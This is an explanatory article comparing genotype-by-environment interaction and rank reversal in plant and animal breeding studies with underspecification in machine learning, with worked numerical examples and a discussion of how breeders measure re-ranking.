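# Rank reversal across environments in genetics and underspecification in machine learning

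## Reaction norms, rank reversal and underspecification explained

A genotype is the hereditary make-up of an organism. The same genotype can do well in one environment and badly in another, so breeders of crops and livestock test their candidates in several places because the ranking may change between them. Geneticists call the general phenomenon genotype-by-environment interaction (G×E). Machine learning has a similar problem. Developers can train one model several times on the same dataset and get versions that perform almost equally well on new data of the same kind but behave differently when the data change. In 2020 a large group of researchers, most of them at Google, called this problem underspecification.

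### Two genotypes in two environments

Suppose two wheat varieties, A and B, each grow on a dry field and a watered one. In the invented yields below, A always gives 10 units on the dry field and 20 on the watered one, so only B's yields change from row to row.

| Pattern | A, dry | A, watered | B, dry | B, watered | B's lead, dry | B's lead, watered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 10 | 20 | 12 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
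| Spreading | 10 | 20 | 12 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Crossing | 10 | 20 | 12 | 17 | 2 | −3 |
| Touching | 10 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 0 | −3 |

Each variety's two yields form a line on a graph with the fields along the bottom and yield up the side. That line is the variety's reaction norm, the set of trait values that one genotype produces across a range of environments. Gomulkiewicz and Stinchcombe, in *Phenotypic Plasticity Made Simple, but Not Too Simple*, call it the most complete description of how a trait depends on the environment. They count almost anything as an environment, including temperature, the presence of other organisms and the organism's own age.

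In the parallel row, water adds 10 units to both varieties. The environment has a substantial effect, but it is the same for both, so there is no G×E. Saltz, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?*, give the general rule that G×E is present if even one pair of genotypes has non-parallel lines. The other three rows all meet that condition, but they have quite different implications for a farmer.

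When the lines spread, B stays ahead by a wider margin. This is a scale interaction, in which differences between genotypes grow or shrink without changing their order, so there is no reason to switch varieties. When the lines cross, B is better on dry land and worse on watered land, which is a rank reversal. In the touching row, the varieties are equal in the dry field but differ by 3 units in the watered field. Saltz and colleagues also draw a version of this last pattern, in which two hypothetical genotypes have nearly the same reaction norm across the environments typical for their population but diverge sharply in environments that are new to it. Biologists call such hidden differences cryptic genetic variation.

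Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. A strictly increasing rescaling of the trait, such as taking logarithms, preserves which genotype yields more on each field, so it cannot remove a crossing. Many interactions without a crossing do disappear under some such rescaling. In the spreading row, B yields 1.2 times as much as A on both fields, so on a logarithmic scale its lead is the same on both and the lines become parallel. The touching row remains an interaction on every such scale, because equal yields stay equal and unequal yields stay unequal. An interaction also remains when one genotype improves and the other declines without their lines meeting. On every such scale, the gap grows if the leader improves and shrinks if the leader declines, so the lines cannot become parallel.

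When the lines cross, the better variety also depends on how common each environment is. In the crossing row, A averages 15 units over the two fields and B averages 14.5, so A looks slightly better. But that average gives dry and watered conditions equal weight. If more than 60% of the land is dry, B has the higher average. Gomulkiewicz and Stinchcombe complain that biologists usually give each experimental treatment equal replication and rarely measure how often organisms meet each environment in nature. If the lines were parallel or spreading, the same variety would be better whatever the weights.

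### Water fleas and correlated traits

Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, traces the term "reaction norm" to a 1909 paper by Woltereck, a zoologist who wanted to refute the view that evolution proceeds by sudden jumps. Woltereck bred lines of *Daphnia*, water fleas that can reproduce without sex, so that the members of each line were genetically alike. He raised them on different amounts of food and plotted head height against food for each line, and the curves differed between lines. He called each graph a phenotypic curve and used *Reaktionsnorm* for the whole collection of such curves, over every trait and every condition. Biologists now commonly use the term more narrowly, for one trait over the environments of one study.

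One of Woltereck's comparisons, of water fleas from three localities, shows how easily a trial can miss an interaction. On poor food, all three groups had almost equally low heads. On a medium ration, those from the first locality grew tall heads, while those from the second stayed low. On rich food, these two groups were nearly level again. An experimenter who had tested only the poorest and richest diets would have seen two lines that practically coincide and concluded that the two stocks respond alike. Gomulkiewicz and Stinchcombe make this criticism more generally, and advise scepticism about conclusions from studies with only two environments or only straight reaction norms.

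Another useful approach needs only two environments. In *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, Falconer (1952) asked whether a breeder who wants animals that do well in a harsh environment should select them there or in a more favourable one, where the desired character shows more clearly. Falconer treated growth, for example, as two genetically correlated characters, one for each environment, rather than as one character measured in two places. The two are related in the same way as height and weight. Selection on one therefore also changes the other to some extent, and the breeder can compare that indirect gain with the gain from selecting on the target character itself.

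The comparison depends on the cross-environment genetic correlation, r_g, and the heritability in each environment. r_g is the correlation over genotypes between their genetic values in the two environments, and heritability is the share of the variation in an environment that comes from inherited differences. If the breeder selects equally hard in either place, the ratio of indirect to direct gain is r_g × h₁/h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities in the favourable and the harsh environment. Suppose these heritabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. With r_g at 0.8, the ratio is about 1.03, so selecting in the favourable environment works marginally better. With r_g at 0.5, it is about 0.65, so the breeder loses about a third of the gain from direct selection. Falconer thought that indirect selection would seldom be better, and that only an expected large increase in heritability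 could justify it.

Via and Lande (1985) used this idea to model how reaction norms evolve. They treated the values of a trait in different environments as correlated states of one character, and showed that the correlation can hinder evolution towards the best value in each environment. A correlation is also useful alongside a measure of the interaction's size, because that measure can be the same whether or not the order changes. In the crossing row, B's lead changes by 5 units between the fields, from 2 to −3. A lead that grew from 2 to 7 would also change by 5 units and contribute just as much to the G×E variance, without changing the order.

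### Models that tie on the test

In the simplest setting, a machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on a set of labelled examples. These examples are drawn from a population of possible cases called the training distribution. To test whether the model has learned anything beyond the examples themselves, developers set aside some cases at random and don't train on them. The cases in this held-out test are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. The random seed is the number that fixes the chance choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed normally end with different weights.

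A good held-out score supports a prediction about future cases only if they resemble the training cases, and often they don't. *Tutorial* (2019), a guide to safe and reliable machine learning, describes dataset shift as a difference between the training and test distributions, and mentions changes in practice or policy among the causes. For example, a hospital may start ordering a blood test for different patients, which changes what the result indicates. "Distribution shift" is the more general term for a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on, which are then called out-of-distribution.

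D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline, meaning the whole procedure from data to finished model, takes in data from a training distribution P and returns a predictor f from a class of functions F. It is designed to return an f with low risk, which is the expected error on cases from P. Usually many predictors in F have risks close to the lowest attainable. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for this set of near-optimal predictors, and they call the pipeline underspecified if it could return many different members of it. This becomes a problem when members of F* behave differently on distributions other than P, because nothing in the pipeline distinguishes between them and the choice of which one it returns is arbitrary.

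Their simplest analogy is a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. A small model shows the mechanism. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that in the training distribution x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the correct answer equals both. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Here it changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays where the random starting point put it. One random seed might produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.2 and 0.8. When x₁ = x₂ = 5, both models predict 5. If the distribution shifts so that x₂ drops to 0 while x₁ and the correct answer stay at 5, the first model predicts 4.5 and the second predicts 1. More data from the training distribution would not have helped,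 because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case it contains.

The definition is imprecise about what counts as "near-optimal". If the set F* is too broad, it will include predictors that are measurably worse on the held-out test, and their poor performance elsewhere would be unsurprising. Where D'Amour and colleagues have enough retrained models, they check whether the ranking on shifted data follows the ranking on the held-out test. If it does so closely, they take this as a sign that they have defined F* too broadly. They also note that retraining with new seeds gives only a conservative picture, because the runs reach only some members of F*. Before 2020, researchers had already studied this set as the "Rashomon set", and had used "predictive multiplicity" for the existence of competing models that fit about equally well.

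### Failing alike and failing differently

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with another source of failure on new data, which they call structural failure. One of their examples is a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show, so the ink carried real information about the label, and a predictor with the lowest possible risk on such data has to use it. In the clinic, the model should contribute to the diagnosis, so there would be no ink for it to use. Training the model again with another seed would not fix the problem, since every good run would rely on the ink.

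In the underspecified case, by contrast, a sound predictor does no worse than the others on the held-out test. The small model above with weights of 1 and 0 is as accurate on the training distribution as any other and would have stayed accurate after the shift, but nothing in the training data favors it. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference which here means that the training distribution contains too few cases, or none, in which the useful feature and the misleading one differ.

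Structural failure and underspecification call for different remedies. To address structural failure, researchers have proposed collecting data in several environments and looking for relations that hold in all of them, which may reduce accuracy on the original distribution. For underspecification, it may be enough to add a requirement that selects the right members of F*, and D'Amour and colleagues report signs that this can be done without reducing held-out accuracy.

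Developers can distinguish structural failure from underspecification by retraining. They train the model several times, confirm that the versions tie on the held-out test, and give all of them a stress test, which is an evaluation on data built or chosen to probe behaviour that held-out accuracy does not test. If every version's performance drops by about the same amount, the failure looks structural. If some versions drop a little and others a lot, the pipeline is underspecified for the behaviour being probed. Developers can't tell which has happened from a single trained model, and most who deploy a model deploy just one. *The worst of both worlds* (2022), a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning, also separates underspecification from the kinds of shift that involve misleading features. It adds that conventional practice makes it hard to tell whether an unexpected error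 comes from a shift or from faults in the learning pipeline. Structural failure and underspecification can also occur together, so that all the versions get worse and their results spread out.

### Setting models beside genotypes

A graph can show each trained model's accuracy as a line from the held-out test on the left to the stress test on the right. The lines fall steeply and stay parallel when the failure is structural, but start at nearly the same point and spread apart when it is underspecified. These lines are effectively reaction norms, with trained models in place of genotypes, data distributions in place of environments, and accuracy as the trait. No published work appears to have applied breeders' measures to retrained models in this way. The closest work, *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), concerns crop trials and examines whether explanations drawn from machine-learning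 models of those trials hold up in later seasons.

The similarity extends partly to the causes. Saltz and colleagues point out that selection and chance filter a population's reaction norms only across environments the population has already experienced, so differences that would appear only in other environments can persist. A developer who keeps or discards models by their held-out accuracy applies a filter with the same limit, and F* contains the models that pass.

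But "equal here, different there" is the touching pattern, which does not by itself amount to a crossing. Real scores can obscure the difference because two models almost never tie exactly. Suppose one model scores 76.0% on a held-out test and the other 75.9%, and on shifted data they score 40% and 45%. The order of the scores reverses, but the gap on the held-out test is too small to show which model is better there. If that test has 10,000 cases and exactly one of the two models is right on a tenth of them, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the gap. A second held-out test might well put the other model ahead. These results should therefore be read as a tie in the first environment and a difference in the second. To establish a rank reversal, an experimenter needs a gap in each environment that is too large to be explained by measurement noise, with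 the first model ahead in one and the second ahead in the other. Two different shifts can supply this even when the held-out test can't. For example, one model might be clearly better on blurred photographs and the other on sketches, in which case their lines would cross between those two environments.

The choice of scale can also make two models seem to diverge. Suppose two models make errors on 2% and 4% of the held-out cases, and on 10% and 20% of the shifted ones. The gap in accuracy grows from 2 points to 10, but the second model makes twice as many errors as the first in both settings, so their lines are parallel on a logarithmic scale of error. The first model is more accurate in both settings, so the shift doesn't change which one to choose.

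The number of models also matters. Saltz and colleagues observe that a study with more genotypes is more likely to include one with an unusual reaction norm, and so tends to produce a larger estimate of G×E. The same can happen with retrained models. If one run in twenty has a serious hidden weakness, an experimenter with five seeds will miss it about 77% of the time, and one with fifty seeds will miss it about 8% of the time.

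## Cloned yarrow and selected rats: equal in one environment, different in another

To draw a reaction norm, an experimenter needs to grow or raise the same genotype in at least two environments. This is difficult with most plants and animals, because each individual that grows from a fertilised egg has its own genotype. Botanists have therefore cut plants into pieces and grown the pieces in different places, while animal researchers have bred strains whose members are similar enough to substitute for one another.

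### Yarrow cuttings at three altitudes

In the 1920s Harvey Monroe Hall, a botanist at Berkeley, began moving native Californian plants into contrasting environments. He and two student botanists, William Hiesey and David Keck, gathered these scattered transplants into three gardens: one near sea level at Stanford, one at 4,500 feet at Mather on the western edge of Yosemite, and one at 10,000 feet at Timberline on the park's eastern edge (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). Hall invited the geneticist Jens Clausen to join the group in 1932, and biologists now usually refer to the work as Clausen, Keck and Hiesey's.

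One of their species was yarrow (*Achillea*), a perennial that regrows from cuttings. If they had sown different seeds in each garden instead, they could not have told whether plants at Timberline were short because of the cold or because of their genes. Cuttings of one plant share all its genes, so differences in their height between gardens must come from the surroundings or chance. Differences between two plants' cuttings in the same garden must come from their genotypes or chance. If the gap between the two plants' cuttings changes from garden to garden by more than chance would produce, there is G×E. Saltz and colleagues add that identical copies make an interaction easier to detect, because in wild populations the genes responsible for it occur on many genetic backgrounds, which obscures it.

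Carr (2014) explains the textbook version of the result, a figure by Griffiths and colleagues that covers seven plants, with one cutting of each grown at low, middle and high elevation. No genotype was tallest everywhere. Genotype 4 was the tallest at middle elevation but only middling at the other two. Genotype 1 grew well at low and high elevation but poorly at middle elevation, so the lines for these two plants cross twice. An experimenter who had planted only the lowest and highest gardens would have seen genotype 1 ahead in both and missed the reversal. The same is true for every other plant that outgrew genotype 4 at both low and high elevation, since genotype 4 was taller than all of them at middle elevation. Carr concludes that heights at middle and high elevation cannot be predicted from heights at low elevation.

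One cutting per garden is weak evidence, though, because a stony patch of soil could stunt a cutting and the graph would show this as a response of its genotype. Burdon and Shelbourne (1974), in *The Use of Vegetative Propagules for Obtaining Genetic Information*, recommend cuttings as an efficient source of genetic information about forest trees, but they specify two or more per clone for estimating how much of the variation is genetic. Saltz and colleagues mention genetically identical fish that developed radically different, highly repeatable behaviour even in seemingly identical laboratory conditions, much as models diverge when developers retrain them with new seeds. The seven-plant figure therefore illustrates crossing reaction norms well, but it doesn't show how much of the crossing is genetic. Height also isn't the same as success, since a short plant may survive a mountain winter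 better than a tall one.

The group's other well-known comparison used plants from different places. An online essay, *Clausen, Keck, Hiesey* (2006), shows clones from five sites at different elevations, from San Gregorio to Big Horn Lake, in all three gardens. Natural selection may have adapted each population to its own site over many generations. Saltz and colleagues distinguish such differences between populations from G×E within one population. They regard the differences between populations as a trace of G×E in a common ancestor, which can remain even after all members of each population have come to respond alike. A large interaction between coastal and alpine yarrow would therefore not show that neighbouring plants in one meadow respond differently from each other.

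### Maze-bright and maze-dull rats

Breeders can produce two lines of rats that differ reliably in maze learning by repeatedly mating the best learners with each other and the worst with each other. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used two such strains from McGill University. Some young rats grew up in enriched conditions, in groups with many objects to explore, and others grew up in restricted ones. For comparison, other rats of both strains had a normal laboratory upbringing, in groups in barren cages. The researchers then counted each rat's errors in learning mazes.

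After normal rearing, the bright rats averaged 117.0 errors and the dull rats 164.0. Restricted rearing raised the bright rats' average to 169.7, while the dull rats' average changed little, to 169.5. Enriched rearing greatly reduced the dull rats' errors but hardly changed the bright rats'. The dull rats then made only 8.5 more errors than the bright ones, a gap that Cooper and Zubek found was not statistically significant.

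A researcher who had tested only rats from restricted cages would have concluded that generations of selective breeding had no effect. This is the touching pattern from the previous section, and it is the closest biological counterpart to models that tie on one test and separate on another. The bright strain was ahead or level under all three conditions, so this isn't a rank reversal. Unlike underspecified models, which perform similarly on familiar data and differ on unusual data, the rats differed in the ordinary laboratory environment and became similar in the unusual ones.

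The experiment used only 43 rats of the thirteenth generation, 12 of them bright rats in enriched cages. Cooper and Zubek report a t value of 0.819 for the enriched gap (t is the gap divided by its standard error), so the standard error was about 10.4 errors. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 13 errors in the dull strain's favour to 30 in the bright strain's. Thirty errors is nearly two thirds of the gap after normal rearing, so the data don't establish that enrichment made the strains equal.

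The results do support the weaker claim that the gap shrank. It fell by 38.5 errors, from 47 after normal rearing to 8.5 after enrichment. If the gap after normal rearing had about the same standard error as the gap after enrichment, the standard error of the change would be about 14.7, and the observed change is 2.6 times that. The corresponding ratio for restricted rearing is 3.2. Small samples alone therefore probably don't explain the whole pattern.

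A more serious worry is that the maze test's range may have been too narrow. Suppose the test could not register an average worse than about 170 errors or better than about 115, and that rearing actually affected both strains equally, with restriction adding 55 errors and enrichment removing 50. The bright strain's true averages would then be 172, 117 and 67 errors for restricted, normal and enriched rearing, and the dull strain's would be 219, 164 and 114. These reaction norms are parallel, but both strains would score about 170 after restriction and about 115 after enrichment, which is very nearly what Cooper and Zubek observed.

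Mazes do have such limits. Heron (1941), who ran another selection experiment with bright and dull rats, thought his maze had probably reached the limit of its ability to distinguish between rats. For the bright rats, he linked this limit to the test having only 17 trials, and he noted that more trials tended to separate the animals better.

For the enriched rats, the t value gives some evidence against a hard limit on scores. With groups of about this size, a standard error of 10.4 implies that individual rats typically differed from their group's average by more than 20 errors. Since the bright enriched rats did about as well as normal bright ones, who averaged 117, some of them must have scored well below 100. The test could therefore evidently register better scores than 115. It might still have understated differences among the best scores, if each further drop in errors takes a larger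 gain in ability. The same check isn't available for the restricted rats, and both strains may have averaged about 170 errors simply because both failed the test.

Other selected lines have not always behaved this way. In *Experimental modification of brain weight and behavior in mice*, Collins (1970) reared lines selected for high or low brain weight, along with an unselected line, in enriched or isolated conditions. The selected lines differed in learning, and enriched animals did better than isolated ones in a water maze, but Collins found no significant interaction between line and rearing. This doesn't refute the rat result, since both the species and the selected trait were different, but it is a reason not to assume that enrichment generally brings the weaker line up to the level of the stronger.

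### The same mice in three laboratories

Unlike Cooper and Zubek, who made their environments as different as they could, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tried to make theirs the same in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*. They tested eight mouse genotypes at the same time in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. Six were inbred strains, whose members are almost genetically identical, and one was a second-generation cross between two of those strains. The last was a knockout strain that lacked a working gene for one serotonin receptor and otherwise shared the background of one of the inbred strains.

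The laboratories used identical apparatus and protocols, and matched the animals' food, bedding, light cycle and cage-changing days. Testing began at all three sites between 8:30 and 9:00 local time on 20 April 1998. Each laboratory tested 128 mice, 16 of each genotype. Half had been born on site and half had arrived from suppliers five weeks earlier, but this made very little difference.

The table gives the main results as effect sizes from 0 to 1. Each is the share of the variance that a factor would explain if it were the only one in the experiment. A dash marks an effect that did not reach the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01, though it may not have been zero.

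| Measure | Genotype | Laboratory | Genotype × laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in an open box | 0.600 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Vertical movements in the box | 0.788 | 0.281 | – |
| Extra activity after cocaine | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| Entries into arms of a raised maze | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.210 |
| Time in the maze's open arms | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.066 |
| Time to escape from water | 0.221 | – | – |
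| Alcohol drunk | 0.483 | – | – |
| Body weight | 0.408 | 0.204 | 0.071 |

The most stable strain differences were in alcohol drinking. C57BL/6J mice strongly preferred alcohol and DBA/2J mice avoided it at all three sites, as earlier researchers had found. Crabbe and colleagues note that, unlike the other tests, this one ran over several days in the home cage with very little handling. The extremes of general activity were also consistent, with A/J mice relatively inactive and C57BL/6J mice very active at every site.

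Other differences depended on the site. Mice of the 129/SvEvTac strain were much less active in Albany than at the other two sites. In Portland, but not elsewhere, the A/J mice were notably insensitive to cocaine and the hybrids notably responsive. In the open box, the knockout mice moved about as far as their unmodified relatives in Edmonton, but further than them at the other two sites, especially Portland. A researcher in Portland would have concluded that removing the receptor gene makes mice more active, while one in Edmonton would have concluded that it makes no difference.

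The number of entries into the arms of the raised maze came closest to a rank reversal. The knockouts made more entries than their relatives in Portland, about the same number in Edmonton and somewhat fewer in Albany. But the experiment did not establish a reversal, because only the Portland difference was clear and the Albany difference was only a tendency.

Some of the disagreement between laboratories may reflect unstable measures. Each laboratory tested its mice in two batches a week apart, so Crabbe and colleagues could correlate the strain averages from the two batches. For distance moved, the correlations at the three sites were 0.97, 0.74 and 0.87. For time in the open arms, which researchers take as a sign of low anxiety, they were only 0.32, 0.52 and 0.26. A laboratory that ranked the strains by anxiety could not expect the same ranking from its own next batch, let alone from another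 laboratory. This is a problem of reliability, the share of the observed variance between genotypes that comes from real differences.

Some differences between the sites remained, and Crabbe and colleagues could not establish which caused the disagreements. The tap water, humidity and batches of cocaine varied, and only Portland put filters over its cages. Each site also had its own experimenters, and the Edmonton experimenter wore a respirator for every test because of a severe allergy to mice. The cocaine supply could not explain why only the three related 129 strains responded markedly in Edmonton. In a later account for the National Academies, Crabbe stressed that G×E can occur even when nobody can identify its environmental source.

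The researchers concluded that very large strain differences are robust and that smaller ones, such as the effects of most single-gene knockouts, may be specific to one laboratory. Their results fit this conclusion, but they chose strains already known to differ markedly on these tasks, which made genotype look more important than it would among more similar strains. They also say that genotype explained 30 to 80% of the variability for all behaviours, although two rows of their table are below 30%.

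Results that agree across three laboratories at one time may not hold at other times either. Crabbe's group had earlier reported that these knockouts drank much more alcohol than their unmodified relatives, and had replicated the result four times, but none of the three laboratories found the difference in the 1998 tests. Wahlsten and colleagues later compared results across different laboratories and decades (reviewed in MacKay and Anholt, 2007). Differences between genotypes again replicated well, but interactions were pervasive. They averaged 17% of the main effects for general activity and 18% for alcohol preference, even though the three-laboratory trial had detected no interaction for alcohol. The comparison also used cross-environment genetic correlations (r_g), the breeders' usual measure of whether a ranking carries over.

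### How much the interaction varies

The yarrow plants and the maze rats probably became textbook examples because their patterns are so striking, so they are a poor guide to how large G×E usually is. Saltz and colleagues collected studies that measured G×E for many traits at once. In one, Valdar and colleagues recorded 88 physiological and behavioural traits in mice. G×E explained more than 20% of the variation in about half of the traits with a significant interaction, and much less in the rest. More than half of the interactions they tested for physiological traits were significant, compared with fewer than 5% for behavioural traits. The effects were about equally large in both groups, so counting significant results can mislead readers about where interactions are strong.

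In yeast, the amount of G×E detected depends on which environments are compared. Researchers measured the activity of thousands of genes, treating each gene's activity as a separate trait. About half of the genes showed G×E when the type of sugar changed or a heat shock was applied, but fewer than 10% did in two other studies, which used copper sulphate and different growth media. The amount detected also depends on when measurements are taken. One team took them from 5 minutes to 2 hours after a heat shock. For half of the genes with an interaction, the interaction was detectable early but disappeared once the yeast acclimatised, so measuring only at the end would have missed it.

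Populations of one species can also differ in whether they show G×E. When researchers varied the salinity, freshwater sticklebacks showed G×E for survival and marine sticklebacks did not. Saltz and colleagues suggest that responses can vary more in populations with more genetic variation and in traits that change easily with conditions. They also suggest that strong selection on how organisms respond should remove these differences. In one of the yeast studies, genes essential for survival were indeed less likely to show G×E than other genes.

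Saltz and colleagues warn that inbred laboratory strains of species that normally avoid inbreeding can be more sensitive to their environment than wild animals are. These strains may therefore show more G×E, but of a less informative kind. This concern applies to the mice in the three-laboratory trial.

The effect of an unfamiliar environment is harder to predict. Such an environment can expose cryptic genetic variation, which would increase G×E. But Saltz and colleagues also suggest that if an environment is so novel that the organisms fail to perceive what has changed, none of them responds, and G×E shrinks or disappears.

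## Trout families grown on different farms: how breeders measure re-ranking

Trout breeders split each family between farms, because they can't divide a single fish and grow it in several places as botanists do with yarrow. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so the average weight of a family's members on a farm indicates how well that family's genes do there. With enough families, a breeder can estimate the cross-environment genetic correlation, r_g, without growing the same genotype twice.

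### One hundred families at four sites

For *Identifying environmental variables explaining genotype-by-environment interaction for body weight of rainbow trout* (2014), Sae-Lim, Komen and colleagues used fish from a breeding company in Washington State. In August 2009 the company mated 58 males with 100 females to produce 100 full-sib families. It kept a sample of each family's eggs at its breeding station and sent at least 25 eggs per family to each of three other sites: a tank system in West Virginia that recirculates its water, a farm on Lake Titicaca in Peru and a cold-water farm in Germany. The researchers used DNA from fin clips to match each fish at those three sites to its parents. They weighed 8,976 fish at harvest, which came after an average of 288 days at the station, 294 in West Virginia, 357 in Peru and 444 in Germany.

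The average fish weighed 547 g at the station and 376 g in Germany, but this difference gives no information about ranking, since all the families might have lost the same amount. The information about ranking comes from how closely siblings resemble each other. Siblings at one site resemble each other because they share genes, and perhaps also because they shared a tank when young. Siblings at different sites were separated as eggs, so any later resemblance comes almost entirely from their genes. If the effects of genes simply add up, the covariance between full siblings is half the genetic variance when they live at the same site, and half the genetic covariance when they live at different sites. The halves cancel, which leaves

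r_g = C₁₂ / √(C₁₁ × C₂₂)

where C₁₂ is the covariance between siblings at sites 1 and 2, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the covariances between siblings within each site. The textbook chapter by Lynch and Walsh (1998) builds genetic correlations in the same way, from covariances between relatives and estimates of the genetic variances. Sae-Lim and colleagues also used half-siblings and more distant relatives, from six generations of pedigree.

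This approach depends on separating the effects of genes from those of shared surroundings. The trout researchers tried to include an effect for early family rearing, but they couldn't distinguish it from the genetic effects with their software, so they left it out. The rearing effect had explained at most 4% of the variation in an earlier analysis of the same fish, so the omission probably did little harm.

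Plant breeders can avoid the problem by using clones. Branchereau, Hardner and colleagues (2023), in *Genotype-by-environment and QTL-by-environment interactions in sweet cherry*, grafted 121 genotypes from a single cross and planted copies at five European sites. According to the course notes *Estimation of GxE* (2017), the ideal design is to test the same animal or its clones in every environment, but animal breeders usually have to work from large pedigrees instead.

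### Direct estimates and fitted lines

Sae-Lim and colleagues estimated r_g in several ways. In their multivariate model, weight at each site is a separate trait, as Falconer had proposed. They estimated a genetic variance for each site and a genetic covariance for each pair, without assuming anything about what distinguishes the sites. The r_g between the breeding station and each other site was 0.61 for West Virginia, 0.25 for Peru and 0.53 for Germany, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.13. These correlations are low for a company that selects its breeding fish at the station and sells their descendants elsewhere.

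Their reaction-norm model instead gives each fish a genetic intercept and a genetic slope, which together describe how its expected weight changes with a measured environmental variable. The variances of the intercept and slope, and the covariance between them, are enough to calculate r_g between any two values of that variable. With age at harvest as the variable, r_g between the station and the same three sites was 0.99, 0.91 and 0.57. These figures imply that families would keep almost the same order in West Virginia and Peru, which contradicts the direct estimates.

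The contradiction arises because the model uses straight lines. Lines that cross only gradually can't change order much over a short distance, and the fish in West Virginia were only about a week older at harvest than those at the station. The model therefore had to give the two sites a correlation close to 1. With other variables, different pairs of sites come out as nearly identical:

| Basis of the estimate | Station and West Virginia | Station and Peru | Station and Germany |
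|---|---|---|---|
| Line against age | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Line against water temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Line against dissolved oxygen | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Line against age × temperature | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Line against day length | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Direct (multivariate) | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Peru and the station, for example, had similar water temperatures and oxygen levels, so the models based on those two variables both estimated a correlation of 0.99 between the two sites. Age fitted the data worst of the five variables.

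Sae-Lim and colleagues used straight lines because a sufficiently flexible curve through four sites would reproduce the direct estimates with any variable, even a meaningless one. With straight lines, they could see which variable came closest to those estimates. The product of age and temperature came closest, followed by day length, which they defined as the longest day during rearing minus the average day, with the sign reversed for Peru. Both variables set Peru well apart from the station. But a high-altitude lake differs from a hatchery in Washington State in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that four sites give them little power to identify the cause.

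This problem doesn't arise with only two environments, because a straight line can pass through any two points. In *Genetics of Growth Reaction Norms in Farmed Rainbow Trout*, Sae-Lim, Mulder and colleagues (2015) analysed 43,040 Finnish trout raised in either fresh water or the Baltic Sea, and found an r_g of 0.73. They note that, with two environments, the results of a reaction-norm model can be converted into those of a multi-trait model, and vice versa.

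### Separating scale from re-ranking

An r_g below 1 shows that genetic values in two environments don't fall on a single line, but it ignores any change in how widely they spread. The geneticist Alan Robertson published a formula in 1959 that combines both effects. If s₁ and s₂ are the genetic standard deviations in the two environments, the interaction variance is

V_GE = ½ × [(s₁ − s₂)² + 2 × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − r_g)]

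The first term is the scale interaction, which is zero when the genotypes differ by equal amounts in both environments. The second is the re-ranking term, which is zero when r_g is 1. *Gene-by-Temperature Interactions and Candidate Plasticity Genes for Morphological Traits in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of fruit flies raised at 17 and 25°C, used the formula to separate the two.

The expression in the formula's square brackets is the variance, across genotypes, of the difference between their genetic values in the two environments. If all genotypes changed by the same amount, this variance would be zero and their reaction norms would be parallel. The factor of one half appears because an analysis of variance divides each genotype's departure from the average change equally between the two environments.

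The formula distinguishes the first section's two wheat examples, which have the same interaction variance. B's lead grew from 2 units to 7 in one example and changed from 2 to −3 in the other. With only two varieties, the size of the lead is proportional to the standard deviation, so we can use it instead. When the lead grew, r_g is 1, so the bracket is (2 − 7)² = 25, all from the scale term. When the lead reversed, r_g is −1, so the scale term is (2 − 3)² = 1 and the re-ranking term is 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24, which also total 25.

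The published genetic variances and direct estimates of r_g allow the same calculation for the trout. The genetic standard deviation was about 57 g at the station, 60 g in Peru and 40 g in Germany. For the station and Peru, the scale part of the interaction variance is about 2 square grams and the re-ranking part about 2,570. For the station and Germany, where the spreads differ much more, the scale part is about 145 and the re-ranking part about 1,090, so re-ranking still makes up 88% of the interaction.

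Yamada (1962) showed in *Genotype by Environment Interaction and Genetic Correlation of the same Trait* that breeders can also get r_g from an ordinary analysis of variance. The usual shortcut is to divide the variance of the genotypes' average effects by the sum of that variance and V_GE. This is exact only when s₁ and s₂ are equal. Otherwise it counts the scale interaction as re-ranking and underestimates r_g. For the station and Germany, the shortcut would give 0.50 instead of 0.53.

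With many environments, breeders often summarise each genotype by the slope of its reaction norm, but the slopes combine changes in scale with re-ranking. Waters, van der Werf and colleagues (2023), in *Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis of stability*, separated the two in 652 barley genotypes grown at 15 Australian locations. They used the average yield at each location, from 1.45 to 4.84 tonnes per hectare, as the environmental variable. If better locations only magnified the differences between genotypes, the genotypes with the highest average yield would also have the steepest slopes, and a breeder could predict the slope perfectly from the average. Falconer therefore proposed squaring the correlation between intercept and slope, with the intercept placed at the average environment. The result is the share of the variance in slopes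 that comes from scale, and the rest comes from re-ranking.

Waters and colleagues used this idea to remove the predictable part of each barley genotype's slope. They compared the ordinary and corrected slopes with stability estimates from a factor-analytic model, which infers hidden environmental factors from the yields and can separate the two kinds of interaction. The correlation was about 0.25 for the ordinary slopes and between 0.80 and 0.85 for the corrected ones. This is good evidence that scale had dominated the ordinary slopes. However, both sets of estimates came from the same trials, so their agreement doesn't show that either would predict the barley's performance in a new season.

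### What selection at the station gains elsewhere
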